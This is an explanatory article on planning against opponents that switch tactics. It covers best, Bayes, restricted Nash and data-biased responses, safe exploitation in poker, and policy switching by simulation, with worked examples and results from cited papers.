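# Planning against opponents that switch tactics: robust best responses and policy switching

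## The setting: an adversary that changes tactics

Planning against an opponent that switches tactics is a problem in multi-agent decision making, a field that draws on game theory, reinforcement learning and robotics. An agent, or a team of agents, faces an adversary that switches between a small number of tactics, and must choose its own behaviour without knowing which tactic the adversary is using or how long the adversary will keep using it. In *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) mention robot soccer teams that change between predefined behaviours to suit the situation, and attackers in wildlife and fishery protection who vary their habits so that guards can't predict them.

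Robot capture the flag shows the difficulty on a small scale. Two teams of two or three robots split a field between them, and each team's flag sits at one of ten points in its own half. A team wins when one of its robots reaches the other side's flag, and it loses points when one of its robots is caught in the other half. Suppose the red team alternates between keeping all its robots home to defend and sending them all across the line to look for the blue flag. While red defends, blue can send every robot forward, because nobody threatens its flag. Once red attacks, the same plan leaves blue's flag unguarded. This version of the game comes from Hoang, Xiao and colleagues (2017), *Near-Optimal Adversarial Policy Switching for Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-Agent Systems*, in which a plan tuned to an all-defence opponent averaged 481 points against that opponent and 127 against an all-out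 attack. Blue's robots also see only what is near them, so they learn of red's change late and a little at a time.

### Games and policies

The usual model for such encounters is the Markov game, or stochastic game. It consists of a set of players, a set of states (here, the positions of all robots and flags), a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward for each player at each step. The players act simultaneously. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ below 1. With a single player the model reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard description of one agent planning in an uncertain world, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) sets out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*

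A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy uses only the current state and, in games of fixed length, the current step number. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with this class. A history-dependent policy may use everything the player has seen and done so far.

History matters most under partial observability, when players receive observations and not the state itself. Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, write a player's local history at time t as h_t = (o_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), its observations and its own actions in order. A policy π then gives a probability π(a | h_t) to each action. If a bar marks the opponent's side, the agent's expected return is

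J(π, π̄) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t, ā_t) ].

J depends on both policies, so we can evaluate π only against a specified opponent or set of opponents. A best response to π̄ is a policy π that maximizes J(π, π̄). The local history contains no rewards, so an agent in this model may have to play a whole game without learning its score.

A two-player game is zero-sum when one side's reward is always the negative of the other's, and general-sum otherwise. Capture the flag is nearly zero-sum, since a capture gives one team 500 points and takes 500 from the other. But every robot on both teams also loses a point per time step, so the totals do not quite cancel. In a zero-sum game, an opponent that pursues its own interest does the agent as much harm as it can, and the game has a value, the return that the agent can guarantee against any opponent. In a general-sum game, a self-interested opponent may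 have no reason to hurt the agent, so planning for the worst case can be needlessly pessimistic.

Worst-case guarantees can also be pessimistic in zero-sum games. Garrido-Merchán works through a two-state example in which one player can guarantee itself 4.74 but earns 6.71 with a particular policy against one opponent, because that opponent is not playing its best. Such gains are the reason to try to work out what the opponent is doing.

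The two-player model can cover teams. An agent can always treat several adversaries as a single opponent who chooses a joint action, as Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*. But the agent's own team can be treated as one player only if its members share what they see. Otherwise each member must also predict teammates whose observations it lacks, which puts the planning problem in a higher complexity class.

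### Tactics and the rules for changing them

An action is what a player does at one step. A tactic is a complete high-level policy, such as "defend the left flank", that specifies the opponent's action in every situation. A switching rule determines when the opponent changes tactics and which tactic it adopts next. Someone who has watched red for ten seconds has seen some actions, which may suggest a tactic but give very little information about the switching rule.

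The agent's side has the same layers. A response is a complete policy that the agent or team prepares in advance, usually to do well against one tactic. The known tactics and the responses prepared for them form the library, which stays fixed during play. A selector uses what the agent has seen so far to choose which response to follow now. Other papers use different terms for all of these. Hoang and colleagues call a response a stratagem, while Kalanther and colleagues call responses experts and the selector an orchestrator. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey by Albrecht and Stone (2017), uses "type" for a complete specification of how another agent behaves.

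Opponents differ in when they can change tactics. The most restricted kind picks a tactic once per episode, which is one complete play of the game. Kalanther and colleagues study an opponent that draws its policy from a known distribution at the start and keeps it to the end. The agent doesn't know which policy was drawn, but every observation is evidence about that same policy, so evidence accumulates. Liu and colleagues let the opponent choose again before each episode but not during one. What the agent has learned may then go out of date, but only when a new episode starts, and the agent knows in advance when that will be. The red team in the opening case can change tactics in the middle of an episode, so even a recent observation may describe a tactic that red has already abandoned.

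All of these are what Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call abrupt changes, in which the opponent's policy can change by any amount from one step to the next. They contrast this with slow adaptation, in which successive policies differ only slightly. An agent can follow slow adaptation by gradually discounting old data, but a jump from defence to attack makes that data misleading immediately.

Opponents also differ in why they change. An oblivious opponent changes tactic for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent's behaviour: red might switch every three minutes, or roll dice. A responsive opponent changes in answer to the agent, as when red attacks because it has noticed that blue left its flag alone. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give an exact version. Their adversary fixes a loss function f_t for every round before play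 begins, and this function may depend on all the player's actions up to round t. The adversary is oblivious if the past actions drop out,

f_t(x_1, …, x_{t−1}, x_t) = f_t(x′_1, …, x′_{t−1}, x_t)

for all possible pasts x and x′. An adversary with a memory of m rounds lies in between, since its losses depend on the current action and the m before it.

An opponent is oblivious in its choice of tactics if it could have written down the whole sequence of tactics before play. It can still react to the agent while following a tactic. For example, a red robot that swerves to tag a blue intruder is reacting to blue, but red is still oblivious in this sense if it fixed its schedule of defence and attack beforehand. Against an oblivious opponent, one can ask how another response would have done over the same sequence of tactics. With a responsive opponent, another response might have led it to choose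 different tactics, so the usual measure of regret (the reward lost compared with a benchmark such as the best single policy in hindsight) loses much of its meaning.

The two distinctions are largely independent. An opponent that changes tactics only between episodes may do so on a fixed schedule or in response to how the agent played in the last one.

### One policy or several tactics

Formally, an opponent that switches tactics is nothing new. Let its tactics be τ_1, …, τ_K, and let w_k(h̄) be the probability that it is following tactic k after local history h̄. The probability that it takes action ā is then

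π̄(ā | h̄) = Σ_k w_k(h̄) τ_k(ā | h̄).

The right-hand side depends only on h̄ and ā, so it is one ordinary history-dependent policy. The weights w_k account for any private coin tosses in the switching rule, and the course of play has the same distribution as before. Kalanther and colleagues write the agent's side in the same form. A selector μ over responses π_i gives π_μ(a | h) = Σ_i μ(i | h) π_i(a | h), which is again a single policy.

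A switching opponent therefore has a best response, like any other opponent, and it is a single policy, though probably one that relies heavily on history. A single policy can also reproduce anything a selector does. If switching beats a fixed policy in practice, the fixed policy must have been limited, because its designer picked it from a short list, gave it little memory, or could not train it well enough.

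There is also more than one way to divide a policy into tactics. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Because the behaviour is the same either way, a modeller can describe tit-for-tat as a single tactic that never changes or as two tactics, "always cooperate" and "always defect", with a rule that switches between them based on the other player's previous move.

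Describing the opponent by its tactics makes the planning problem smaller. Suppose a game lasts ten rounds, and in each round the opponent picks one of two tactics after seeing which of three responses the agent used in each earlier round. A deterministic rule for the opponent must specify a tactic for every possible record of the agent's past responses. There are 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^9 = 29,524 such records, so there are 2^29,524 different rules. If the opponent instead drops its current tactic each round with a fixed probability that depends only on that tactic, two probabilities describe the switching completely.

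The agent's own problem also becomes simpler. Garrido-Merchán states that when the other players follow fixed Markov policies, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. When they have a finite internal memory that the agent cannot see, it faces a partially observable one, with their memory as a hidden part of the state. If an opponent has K Markov tactics and its next tactic depends only on the current one and the state of the game, that memory is just the label of the current tactic. If the agent can see everything else, it needs only a belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each of the K tactics, and can discard the rest of the history. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe an early model of this sort, the hidden-mode Markov decision process, in which the environment switches randomly among several modes. Even with this simplification, planning in partially observable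 problems is still hard in the worst case.

A more practical benefit is that the agent's environment is stationary while the opponent keeps to one tactic, and good planning methods exist for stationary environments. Hoang and colleagues therefore solve one problem per tactic before play. During play, the team chooses among a few precomputed responses rather than all sequences of moves.

Modelling an opponent as switching between a fixed set of tactics relies on an assumption that may be false. Albrecht and Stone call changing behaviour notoriously difficult to model because there is essentially no constraint on what another agent may do in future, and they list switching between stationary behaviours as one of several ways to impose a constraint. If the opponent is following none of the modelled tactics, a belief over them can still settle firmly on one, because it only measures how likely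 each tactic is relative to the others.

### A running example

A small game makes the comparison concrete. In each round the opponent plays tactic T1 or T2, and the agent plays one of three responses. B1 is the best response to T1, B2 is the best response to T2, and R is a cautious policy that does fairly well against both. The agent's payoffs per round are these:

| Response | against T1 | against T2 |
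|---|---|---|
| B1 | 10 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 10 |
| R | 6 | 6 |

The agent must choose its response before the round starts. After the round, a scout reports "north" or "south". The report is "north" with probability 0.8 if the opponent played T1 and with probability 0.2 if it played T2. The agent sees its payoffs only when the game is over, so during play the reports are its only evidence of the opponent's tactics.

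R is the minimax choice, the one with the best worst-case result. It earns at least 6, while B1 and B2 can each earn 0. No mixture of the three guarantees more than 6. Suppose the agent plays B1, B2 and R with probabilities p, q and r, which sum to 1. It expects 10p + 6r against T1 and 10q + 6r against T2. The average of these is 5(p + q) + 6r = 5 + r, and the smaller cannot exceed the average, so the guarantee is at most 5 + r, which reaches 6 only when r = 1. An even mixture of B1 and B2 guarantees an expected payoff of 5, so R would no longer be the minimax choice if it earned less than 5.

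A selector cannot improve on this guarantee either. If the opponent chooses its tactic by tossing a fair coin before every round, past reports carry no information about the next tactic. B1 and B2 then each earn 5 on average and R earns 6, so switching among the three cannot earn more than 6 on average. Switching can help only if the opponent's changes follow some pattern, and the simplest pattern is that a tactic tends to last.

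Methods for this problem fall into two families. In the first, the agent commits to one policy for the whole game. It may choose a best response to the strategy it expects, such as B1 if it is fairly sure of T1, or a robust response such as R, which limits the damage if that expectation is wrong. In the second, the agent keeps B1, B2 and perhaps R in a library, and a selector switches among them.

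The crudest selector plays the response that matches the last report. It earns 8 on average if the tactic has not changed since that report, because the scout is right four times in five, and 2 if it has. When the opponent keeps its tactic from one round to the next with probability s, the selector averages 8s + 2(1 − s) = 2 + 6s. This exceeds R's 6 only if s is above two thirds, which means that a tactic lasts more than three rounds on average. Against an opponent that strictly alternates between T1 and T2, the selector averages 2 a round. A selector designed for this alternation would play the response to the tactic that was not reported and average 8.

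## Committing to one policy: best, average-case and robust responses

An agent that commits to one policy for the whole game must first decide what to assume about the opponent. At one extreme, it assumes it knows the opponent's strategy and plays a best response. In the running example, the best response to an opponent that always plays T1 is B1, which earns 10 points a round.

Usually the agent has only a guess, which gives T1 probability q and T2 probability 1 − q. The Bayes response is the policy with the highest expected return under these probabilities. B1 averages 10q, B2 averages 10(1 − q), and R earns 6 whatever q is, so the Bayes response is B1 when q is above 0.6, B2 when q is below 0.4, and R in between.

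A Bayes response is also a best response to a single strategy, the one equivalent to the opponent's mix of tactics. That strategy is not the plain average of the tactics, because the weight on each tactic depends on the history. For example, if red tosses a coin at the start and then attacks or defends throughout, a red robot that is still at home after a minute almost certainly belongs to a defending team, so nearly all the weight is then on defending.

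At the other extreme the agent assumes nothing about q and plays the minimax policy, R. In a two-player zero-sum game the minimax policy is the agent's half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, and it secures the value of the game, v. The exploitability of a policy is the distance between v and the policy's worst result:

ex(π) = v − min_π̄ J(π, π̄).

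A policy is ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. If the running example is zero-sum, then v is 6, R has exploitability 0, and B1 has exploitability 6. For an agent with q = 0.61, the Bayes response is B1. Choosing B1 over R raises the agent's expected payoff from 6 to 6.1 points but lowers its worst case from 6 to 0.

### Why a best response is brittle

The best measurements of this problem come from poker. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) studied two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bets have fixed sizes. They measured winnings in millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand; a player who always folds loses 750 per hand. The game has about 9.17 × 10^17 states, too many to compute an exact best response at the time. So they watched each of seven poker programs play, typically for 5 million hands against a player that called and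 raised at random. They recorded how often each program took each action in a simplified game that groups similar hands together, then computed a best response to those frequencies.

Each response beat the program it was meant for, often by a lot, but generally lost to the others. The response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 millibets a hand from A60 but lost 701 to another weak program, A80. Although A60 loses by 93 to an approximate equilibrium strategy, it beat all six best responses to the other programs. Even small errors in the model reduced winnings. Two of the programs came from the same equilibrium computation and differed only in how long it had run. One of them lost 106 to its own best response but only 75 to the best response to the other.

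A best response is optimized only against the opponent model, so it accepts any risk outside the model for even a tiny gain inside it. This is worst when the opponent is nearly perfect. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) studied Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game with two betting rounds, which is small enough to calculate exactly. The full best response to the least flawed opponent was the most exploitable of the responses plotted, at 3.01 chips a hand. Many actions are almost equally good against such an opponent, and a best response picks one of them outright where an equilibrium strategy would randomize.

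### Restricted Nash responses

The simplest compromise is to choose randomly before each game, playing the best response with probability p and the minimax policy otherwise. The resulting trade-off between gain and exploitability is linear. McCracken and Bowling (2004) sought a better compromise, the ε-safe policy that scores highest against the model, but they could compute it only for rock-paper-scissors.

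Johanson and colleagues found a way to get such policies from an ordinary equilibrium solver. Their restricted Nash response takes four steps:

1. Write down a model m of the opponent, as a complete strategy.
2. Choose p, the weight to give the model.
3. Add a chance move at the start of the game that only the opponent sees. With probability p it forces the opponent to play m, and otherwise the opponent is free.
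4. Solve this altered game for an equilibrium and keep the agent's half.

With p = 0 the result is a minimax policy, and with p = 1 it is a best response to m. For values between 0 and 1, the free opponent knows the agent's policy and exploits its particular weaknesses. As Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) point out in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, this makes the problem harder than finding a best response to a mix of the model and an equilibrium strategy.

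The theorem is that, for any p above 0, a restricted Nash response with exploitability ε earns at least as much against the model as every other ε-safe policy. The proof is short. Call the response π and the free opponent's strategy f. The free opponent minimizes the agent's return, so J(π, f) = v − ε. Any other ε-safe policy π′ earns at least v − ε against f. Since π is a best response to the opponent's overall mix,

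p J(π, m) + (1 − p)(v − ε) ≥ p J(π′, m) + (1 − p) J(π′, f) ≥ p J(π′, m) + (1 − p)(v − ε).

Removing the common term and dividing by p gives J(π, m) ≥ J(π′, m). (When p = 1, π is a plain best response to m, so the inequality is immediate.) The proof is correct, but the theorem concerns winnings against the model, and the real opponent may differ from it. The agent also does not choose ε directly, but has to try values of p and compute the exploitability of each resulting policy.

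The running example is too small to show the benefit of a restricted response. With T1 as the model, a policy that plays B1 with probability b and R otherwise earns 6 + 4b against the model and 6 − 6b at worst. The restricted response is R for p below 0.6 and B1 above it, and the policies that mix the two lie on the same straight line as the coin toss. In poker the agent makes many separate decisions, so it can take the gains that expose it least and leave the others. Johanson and colleagues found strongly curved trade-offs, in which giving up a little of the gain against the model removed much of the exploitability. Li and Huang report that, against one Leduc opponent that calls too often, the response at p = 0.5 took 46% of the best response's gain and had 6% of its exploitability.

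For the matches in full Texas hold'em, Johanson and colleagues chose p for each target so that exploitability in the simplified game was close to 100 millibets a hand. The averages below cover the seven targets and the approximate equilibrium program.

| Target program | Best response, against target | Best response, average | Restricted response, against target | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
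| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

The restricted responses are clearly better all-round players than the best responses. But their averages over the field have a mean of 56, the same as the equilibrium program's average. An agent that picked one of the seven at random and kept it would therefore have done no better, on average, than equilibrium play. The response to A60 has the highest average only because of its result against A60. Over the other seven programs it averages about 7, while the equilibrium program averages about 51. A restricted response limits the loss from a wrong guess about the opponent but does not eliminate it.

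Johanson and colleagues then put four restricted responses in a library and used UCB1, a standard rule for choosing among options by their past rewards, to select among them in matches of 1,000 hands. This did better on average than the equilibrium program against the four targets, and also did better against two competition programs for which the library held no response. When the library held plain best responses instead, UCB1 did poorly against those two programs.

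### Setting p by what the agent has observed

Using one value of p for the whole game treats the model as equally reliable everywhere, which a model built from observation never is. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) tested restricted responses against an over-aggressive program from which a perfect counter-strategy could win 28 millibets a game. With a million observed games, raising p increased winnings against the model, but winnings against the program itself eventually fell. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the response both more exploitable and less profitable. Games the program played against itself were of no use, because they never reached whole regions of the game, and in those regions the model defaulted to predicting a call.

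Their remedy, the data-biased response, moves the coin toss from the start of the game to each of the opponent's decisions. Let I stand for an information set, meaning all the situations that a player cannot tell apart when it has to act. The restricted opponent's strategy is then

σ(a | I) = P(I) m(a | I) + (1 − P(I)) σ′(a | I),

where σ′ is free and P(I) depends on n, the number of times the agent has seen the opponent act at I. With n = 0 the weight is 0, so the agent prepares for the worst wherever it has no data. Johanson and Bowling tried four rules for larger n, all with an upper limit P_max: full weight after one observation, full weight after ten, a linear rise over ten observations, and a curve proportional to n/(s + n), with s = 1.

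The one-observation rule still overfitted. Since it never relies on the default guess, having few observations must be enough to cause overfitting. The other three rules did not overfit, even at P_max = 1. With 100 or 1,000 games, the linear rule gained very little over equilibrium play, but it was only marginally more exploitable for P_max below 1, and it could make some use of self-play data.

The curve has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the agent starts at each information set with a Dirichlet prior, which works like s imaginary observations spread over the actions. After n real observations, its prediction is n/(s + n) times the observed frequencies plus s/(s + n) times the prior frequencies. An agent that can't decide which prior frequencies to use, and wants the best result under the least favourable choice, solves exactly the game above with P(I) = n/(s + n). The same problem gives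 a Bayes response if only one prior is allowed, and the minimax policy if every possible prior is allowed. The proof for restricted Nash responses does not carry over, because it splits the agent's return into a part against the model and a part against a free opponent. With a toss at every decision, the opponent may follow the model at some decisions and play freely at others within a single hand.

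An opponent that switches tactics creates a further difficulty, because the count n measures how much the agent has seen but not whether those observations still describe the opponent. After a thousand observations of red defending, a data-biased response gives nearly full weight to a defending red team, even in the minute after red starts to attack.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

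In a repeated game, an agent can also protect itself with its own earlier gains. Ganzfried and Sandholm once conjectured that no agent could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, v. They disproved this in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), as Jeary and Turrini (2023) recount in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. The 2015 paper shows that safe exploitation is possible when the opponent plays a "gift" strategy, one that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the agent's. The agent can then earn more than v by playing that equilibrium strategy, and can risk the surplus when it tries to exploit the opponent.

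One of their algorithms, known as RWYWE, keeps a running credit k that starts at 0. In each round the agent plays whichever policy does best against its model of the opponent among those with exploitability at most k. Afterwards it updates

k ← k + J(π, ā) − v,

where J(π, ā) is the expected return of the policy it played against what the opponent did. Because π has exploitability at most k, J(π, ā) is at least v − k, and the credit can't fall below 0. The credit after T rounds equals the agent's total expected return minus Tv, so the agent has earned at least the value of the game overall. Winnings from lucky cards don't enter into it, since J averages over the deal. Another of the algorithms, BEFEWP, saves up. It keeps to the best equilibrium strategy until the credit covers a full best response.

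The running example has no gifts. R is the agent's only equilibrium strategy and earns 6 against both tactics, so both tactics are best responses to R. Even if an opponent played T1 for a thousand rounds, a safe agent would still earn 6 a round when it could earn 10, because being predictable is not the kind of mistake the theorem requires.

Suppose the opponent can also blunder by playing T3, against which every response earns 8, and the scout reports the tactic without error. One round of T3 brings the agent's credit to 2. The agent can then play B1 with probability 1/3, which risks at most 2 points. If the opponent plays T2, the agent expects to earn 4 and its credit returns to 0. If the opponent plays T1 instead, the agent expects to earn 7.33 and its credit grows to 3.33. After two more rounds of T1, the credit exceeds 6 and the agent can play B1 with certainty.

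The conditions are strict. The game must be zero-sum, the agent must know v and at least one exact equilibrium strategy, and it must learn the opponent's actions and hidden cards. In the original running example, the scout is wrong one time in five and payoffs stay hidden until the end, so an agent could not track gifts even if there were any. Poker players normally see the opponent's hand only at a showdown. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) addresses this case and measures how much of the hidden behaviour an agent can observe without giving up its guaranteed minimum payoff.

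Jeary and Turrini relax the requirement of an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for large poker games. They replace v with the worst-case return of the agent's starting strategy and count gifts relative to that, so the guaranteed floor is only as good as that strategy. In simplified poker, the modified algorithms did better than playing the starting strategy throughout. McCracken and Bowling's earlier rule also kept a running allowance, but increased it by a small amount each round, and its safety proof holds only as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

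### A fixed budget for exploitability

Li and Huang don't require the agent to win money before risking it. Their agent may play any policy whose exploitability is within a set budget, 0.15 chips a hand in Leduc. It starts with equilibrium play and tracks how often the opponent takes each action, using confidence intervals that remain valid however often the agent checks them. Once an interval lies at least 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency, the agent adds the smallest deviation consistent with the data to its model, computes a data-biased response to that model, and calculates the response's exact exploitability. It plays the new policy only if that exploitability is within the budget. The agent's expected loss therefore stays within the limit even if the model is wrong, though the agent may miss a chance to exploit the opponent.

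They compared this with simpler rules against 24 Leduc opponents that never changed tactics, over 800 hands. Gains are measured in chips per hand above equilibrium play, averaged over the last fifth of the hands.

| Rule | Gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between best response and equilibrium, p = 0.5 | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Data-biased response, fixed p = 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
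| Li and Huang's budget rule | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The coin toss and the two data-biased rules used the same model-building method and earned about the same, but the coin toss left the agent more than thirteen times over the budget. The budget rule has only a small advantage over a well-chosen fixed p, but it enforces the budget, which a fixed p does not. In this test p = 0.5 happened to stay under 0.15, but in a related one p = 0.7 went over by 65%.

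This guarantee is weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's. An agent with a budget of 0.15 may lose that much in expectation on every hand, or up to 120 chips over 800 hands. In practice, Li and Huang saw much smaller losses. Their agent lost at worst 0.0633 on a hand against an opponent that recomputed its best response whenever the agent changed policy, and 0.009 a hand against one that pretended to be weak and then punished the agent.

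*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limits the total amount by which the agent's action probabilities may depart from a fixed anchor policy during a session. The allowance never refills, so before each decision the agent compares the immediate gain from deviating with what the same amount of deviation might earn later. It returns to the anchor when the opponent's recent actions differ sharply from its long-run record, making this one of the few methods here designed for changes of tactic. In a test with delayed opportunities, the agent caught 78% of the valuable ones, against 63% for a version that ignored the future. In Leduc, it gained 0.0718 against weak opponents and lost 0.0126 against the worst one. These are measured results, though, and limiting deviation does not by itself set a stated limit on loss.

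### Larger games and learned responses

Li and Huang's exact check works only in games small enough to search completely. Programs for larger games look a few moves ahead and estimate the rest. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) adapts the idea of safety to that setting by requiring only that trying to exploit the opponent leaves the agent no more exploitable than it would otherwise be.

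Earlier search methods also assumed that the opponent plays perfectly beyond the search horizon, so they missed any weakness that shows up later. Milec and colleagues illustrate this with Battleships on a two-by-two board, against an opponent that always shoots at the top-left corner last. Hiding the single ship there wins every time. The previous method won 25% of games, the same as equilibrium play, when it looked one or two opponent moves ahead, and it found the winning placement only when it looked three ahead. Milec and colleagues let each player choose at the horizon from a short list of complete strategies, and they replace the opponent with the opponent model where the model applies. Their program won every game at every search depth.

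Against four crude fixed strategies in Leduc, the program scored 2.3, 5, 4.2 and 5, while the older method scored 1, 5, 1 and 3. Against 1,000 random opponents the difference was slight, 2.536 to 2.475. All these runs used p = 1, which gives no protection against a wrong model. At lower values of p, the program came closer than the older method to the ideal restricted responses but could not recover an unexploitable strategy, because its list held only two strategies. The method is equivalent to a restricted Nash response if the lists contain every strategy worth considering, which would mean about 10^25 strategies for a mid-sized game of Battleships.

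Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, avoid solving anything during play. They trained one neural network that reads the history of the match, including how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in five kinds of situation, and outputs the agent's next action. It first learned to predict opponents while the agent played close to equilibrium. It then learned to imitate a blend of equilibrium play and the best response to each training opponent, with a weight on equilibrium of

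λ = 0.35 · max(0, 1 − ε/0.40),

where ε is that opponent's exploitability in big blinds per hand. The finished network is a single history-dependent policy that the agent never replaces, though its behaviour changes with what it sees.

Against twelve new Leduc opponents, StratFormer gained an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand over equilibrium play. Most of that came from one wildly aggressive opponent, against which it gained 0.821; the average gain against the other eleven was 0.041. Against a player that called somewhat too often, StratFormer did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play would have. That player's exploitability was 0.23. For a training opponent at that level, the formula puts only 15% of the weight on equilibrium, which looks too low when there is so little to exploit.

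Caen and colleagues describe the agent as nearly as safe as equilibrium play because, against an equilibrium player, it lost only 0.050 a hand more than the equilibrium strategy did. But an equilibrium player doesn't look for weaknesses, so this test doesn't measure exploitability. They also treat equilibrium as the best response to itself, when it is only one of many. A network that learns to always pick the same one of several tied actions can become very exploitable without losing anything in this test. They leave opponents that change strategy mid-match to future work.

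### What a fixed robust policy gives up

In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) criticises equilibrium play for ignoring what the agent has observed, but also calls the success of opponent modelling in such games so far quite limited. Li and Huang's results support both criticisms. Full knowledge of their opponents was worth 1.169 chips a hand, but the budget rule gained only 18% of that, even though the opponents stayed the same for the whole match.

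Some of the shortfall comes from the budget and some from slow confirmation. The agent needs around a thousand observations to confirm that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time when the equilibrium rate is 10%, and 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each type of situation. Among twelve opponents with small faults spread over the whole game, the agent found something to exploit in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents had isolated blunders worth 1.30 to 1.39 chips a hand. The budget rule and the fixed data-biased response both earned nothing from them in 800 hands because the blunders came up too rarely.

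More data does not help a fixed policy much if the opponent alternates between long, equal stretches of T1 and T2. The pooled record converges on an even mix, and R is the best of the three responses to that mix. The agent then earns 6 a round indefinitely, even though it could earn 10 a round by choosing the best response to each stretch separately.

Whether the agent earns more by switching than by playing R depends on how quickly it notices a change of tactic. Suppose each tactic lasts L rounds and the agent takes d rounds to detect a change. During those d rounds it keeps playing the response to the old tactic and earns 0. If it makes no other mistakes, it earns 10(L − d) over the L rounds, while R earns 6L, so switching is better when L is more than 2.5d. An agent that takes four rounds to notice a change therefore does better than R only if each tactic lasts more than ten rounds.

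## Choosing among policies by simulating each pairing

An agent with a simulator of the game can switch responses without first identifying the opponent's tactic. From the current state, it simulates every response in its library against every known tactic. It then briefly follows the response that performed best and repeats the procedure from the new state. To do this, the agent must know the state (in a war game, the position and strength of both armies), and its library must contain a playable policy for each tactic.

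Most papers on this method measure performance as a cost, which the agent tries to minimize. Let C(π, φ)(s) be the expected cost from state s when the agent follows response π and the opponent follows tactic φ until the end.

### Why switching is safe for a single agent

With no opponent, policy switching does at least as well in expectation, from any starting state, as the best single policy it chooses among. Chang, Givan and Chong (2004) proved this in *Parallel Rollout for Online Solution of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. For example, a scheduler for jobs that have deadlines and differ in importance could always take the job with the earliest deadline or always take the most important one, and which policy works better depends on the jobs that are waiting. Under policy switching, the scheduler simulates both policies from the current state, takes one action from the policy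 that performs better, and repeats this at the next state.

The reason is that the scheduler can always carry on as before. Suppose π is the cheapest policy at state x, with expected cost V^π(x). One step later the scheduler is at some state y, and it drops π only if another policy is cheaper from y. A switch can therefore only lower the expected cost of the rest of the run. A lemma in *Stochastic Iterative Approximation for Parallel Rollout and Policy Switching*, by Chang (2008), makes this exact. Let L(x) be the lowest expected cost of any policy in the library from x. Then

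cost(x, π(x)) + γ Σ_y P(y | x, π(x)) L(y) ≤ cost(x, π(x)) + γ Σ_y P(y | x, π(x)) V^π(y) = V^π(x) = L(x).

Applying the inequality again at each later state shows that the total loss from switching is at most L(x). This bound also holds when the environment is random, because the inequality already averages over the possible next states.

Simulated costs are estimates. Chang measures their error by ε, the largest amount by which an estimate of V^π fails to satisfy the one-step equation for π, and bounds the resulting loss by ε(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)², which is 190ε when γ = 0.9. One step of switching raises the estimated cost by at most ε, so applying the same lemma more directly gives a bound of 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε for the same γ.

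Chang and Marcus (2001), in *Markov Games*, extend the idea to two players by having the agent guess the opponent's policy φ. If the guess is right, the opponent is part of the environment and the one-agent argument applies. They use parallel rollout, a close relative of policy switching that compares single actions instead of whole policies, and show that it does at least as well against φ as every policy in the library. They conclude that, since φ was arbitrary, the combined policy does at least as well as each library policy against every opponent. This doesn't follow, because the combined policy depends on φ. In the running example, an agent that guesses T1 plays B1 in every round, so it earns nothing against T2, while B2 would earn 10.

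### Playing every response against every tactic

An agent that can't guess its opponent's tactic has to consider several at once. Sailer, Buro and Lanctot (2007) did this in *Adversarial Planning Through Strategy Simulation* for real-time strategy games, in which two players command armies at the same time, without turns. Sailer's thesis, *Adversarial Planning in RTS Games Through Simulation* (2007), describes the program, RTSplan, at length.

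RTSplan has one list of policies, which serve both as its own responses and as the opponent's possible tactics. It simulates each response i against each tactic j, to the end of the game or for 1,000 seconds of game time, and records the score r_ij. It can then take the minimax response, or treat the table as a game in its own right and solve it for an equilibrium. The equilibrium is a set of probabilities x_i that makes Z as large as possible subject to

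Σ_i r_ij x_i ≥ Z for every tactic j.

RTSplan samples one response from these probabilities and follows it while filling in the next table. Randomizing helped a little. The equilibrium version beat the two minimax versions 21–0 and 19–6 in 100 games against each, and the rest were draws.

The tests took place in a simplified game where each side had four bases, with a group of 20 tanks at each. With eight policies for each side, there were 64 pairings to simulate. RTSplan ran eight of these simulations per tenth of a second of game time, so each choice used information up to 0.8 seconds old. The simulator jumped from one event to the next, such as two groups coming within range, which made it over 800 times faster on average than advancing in tenths of a second.

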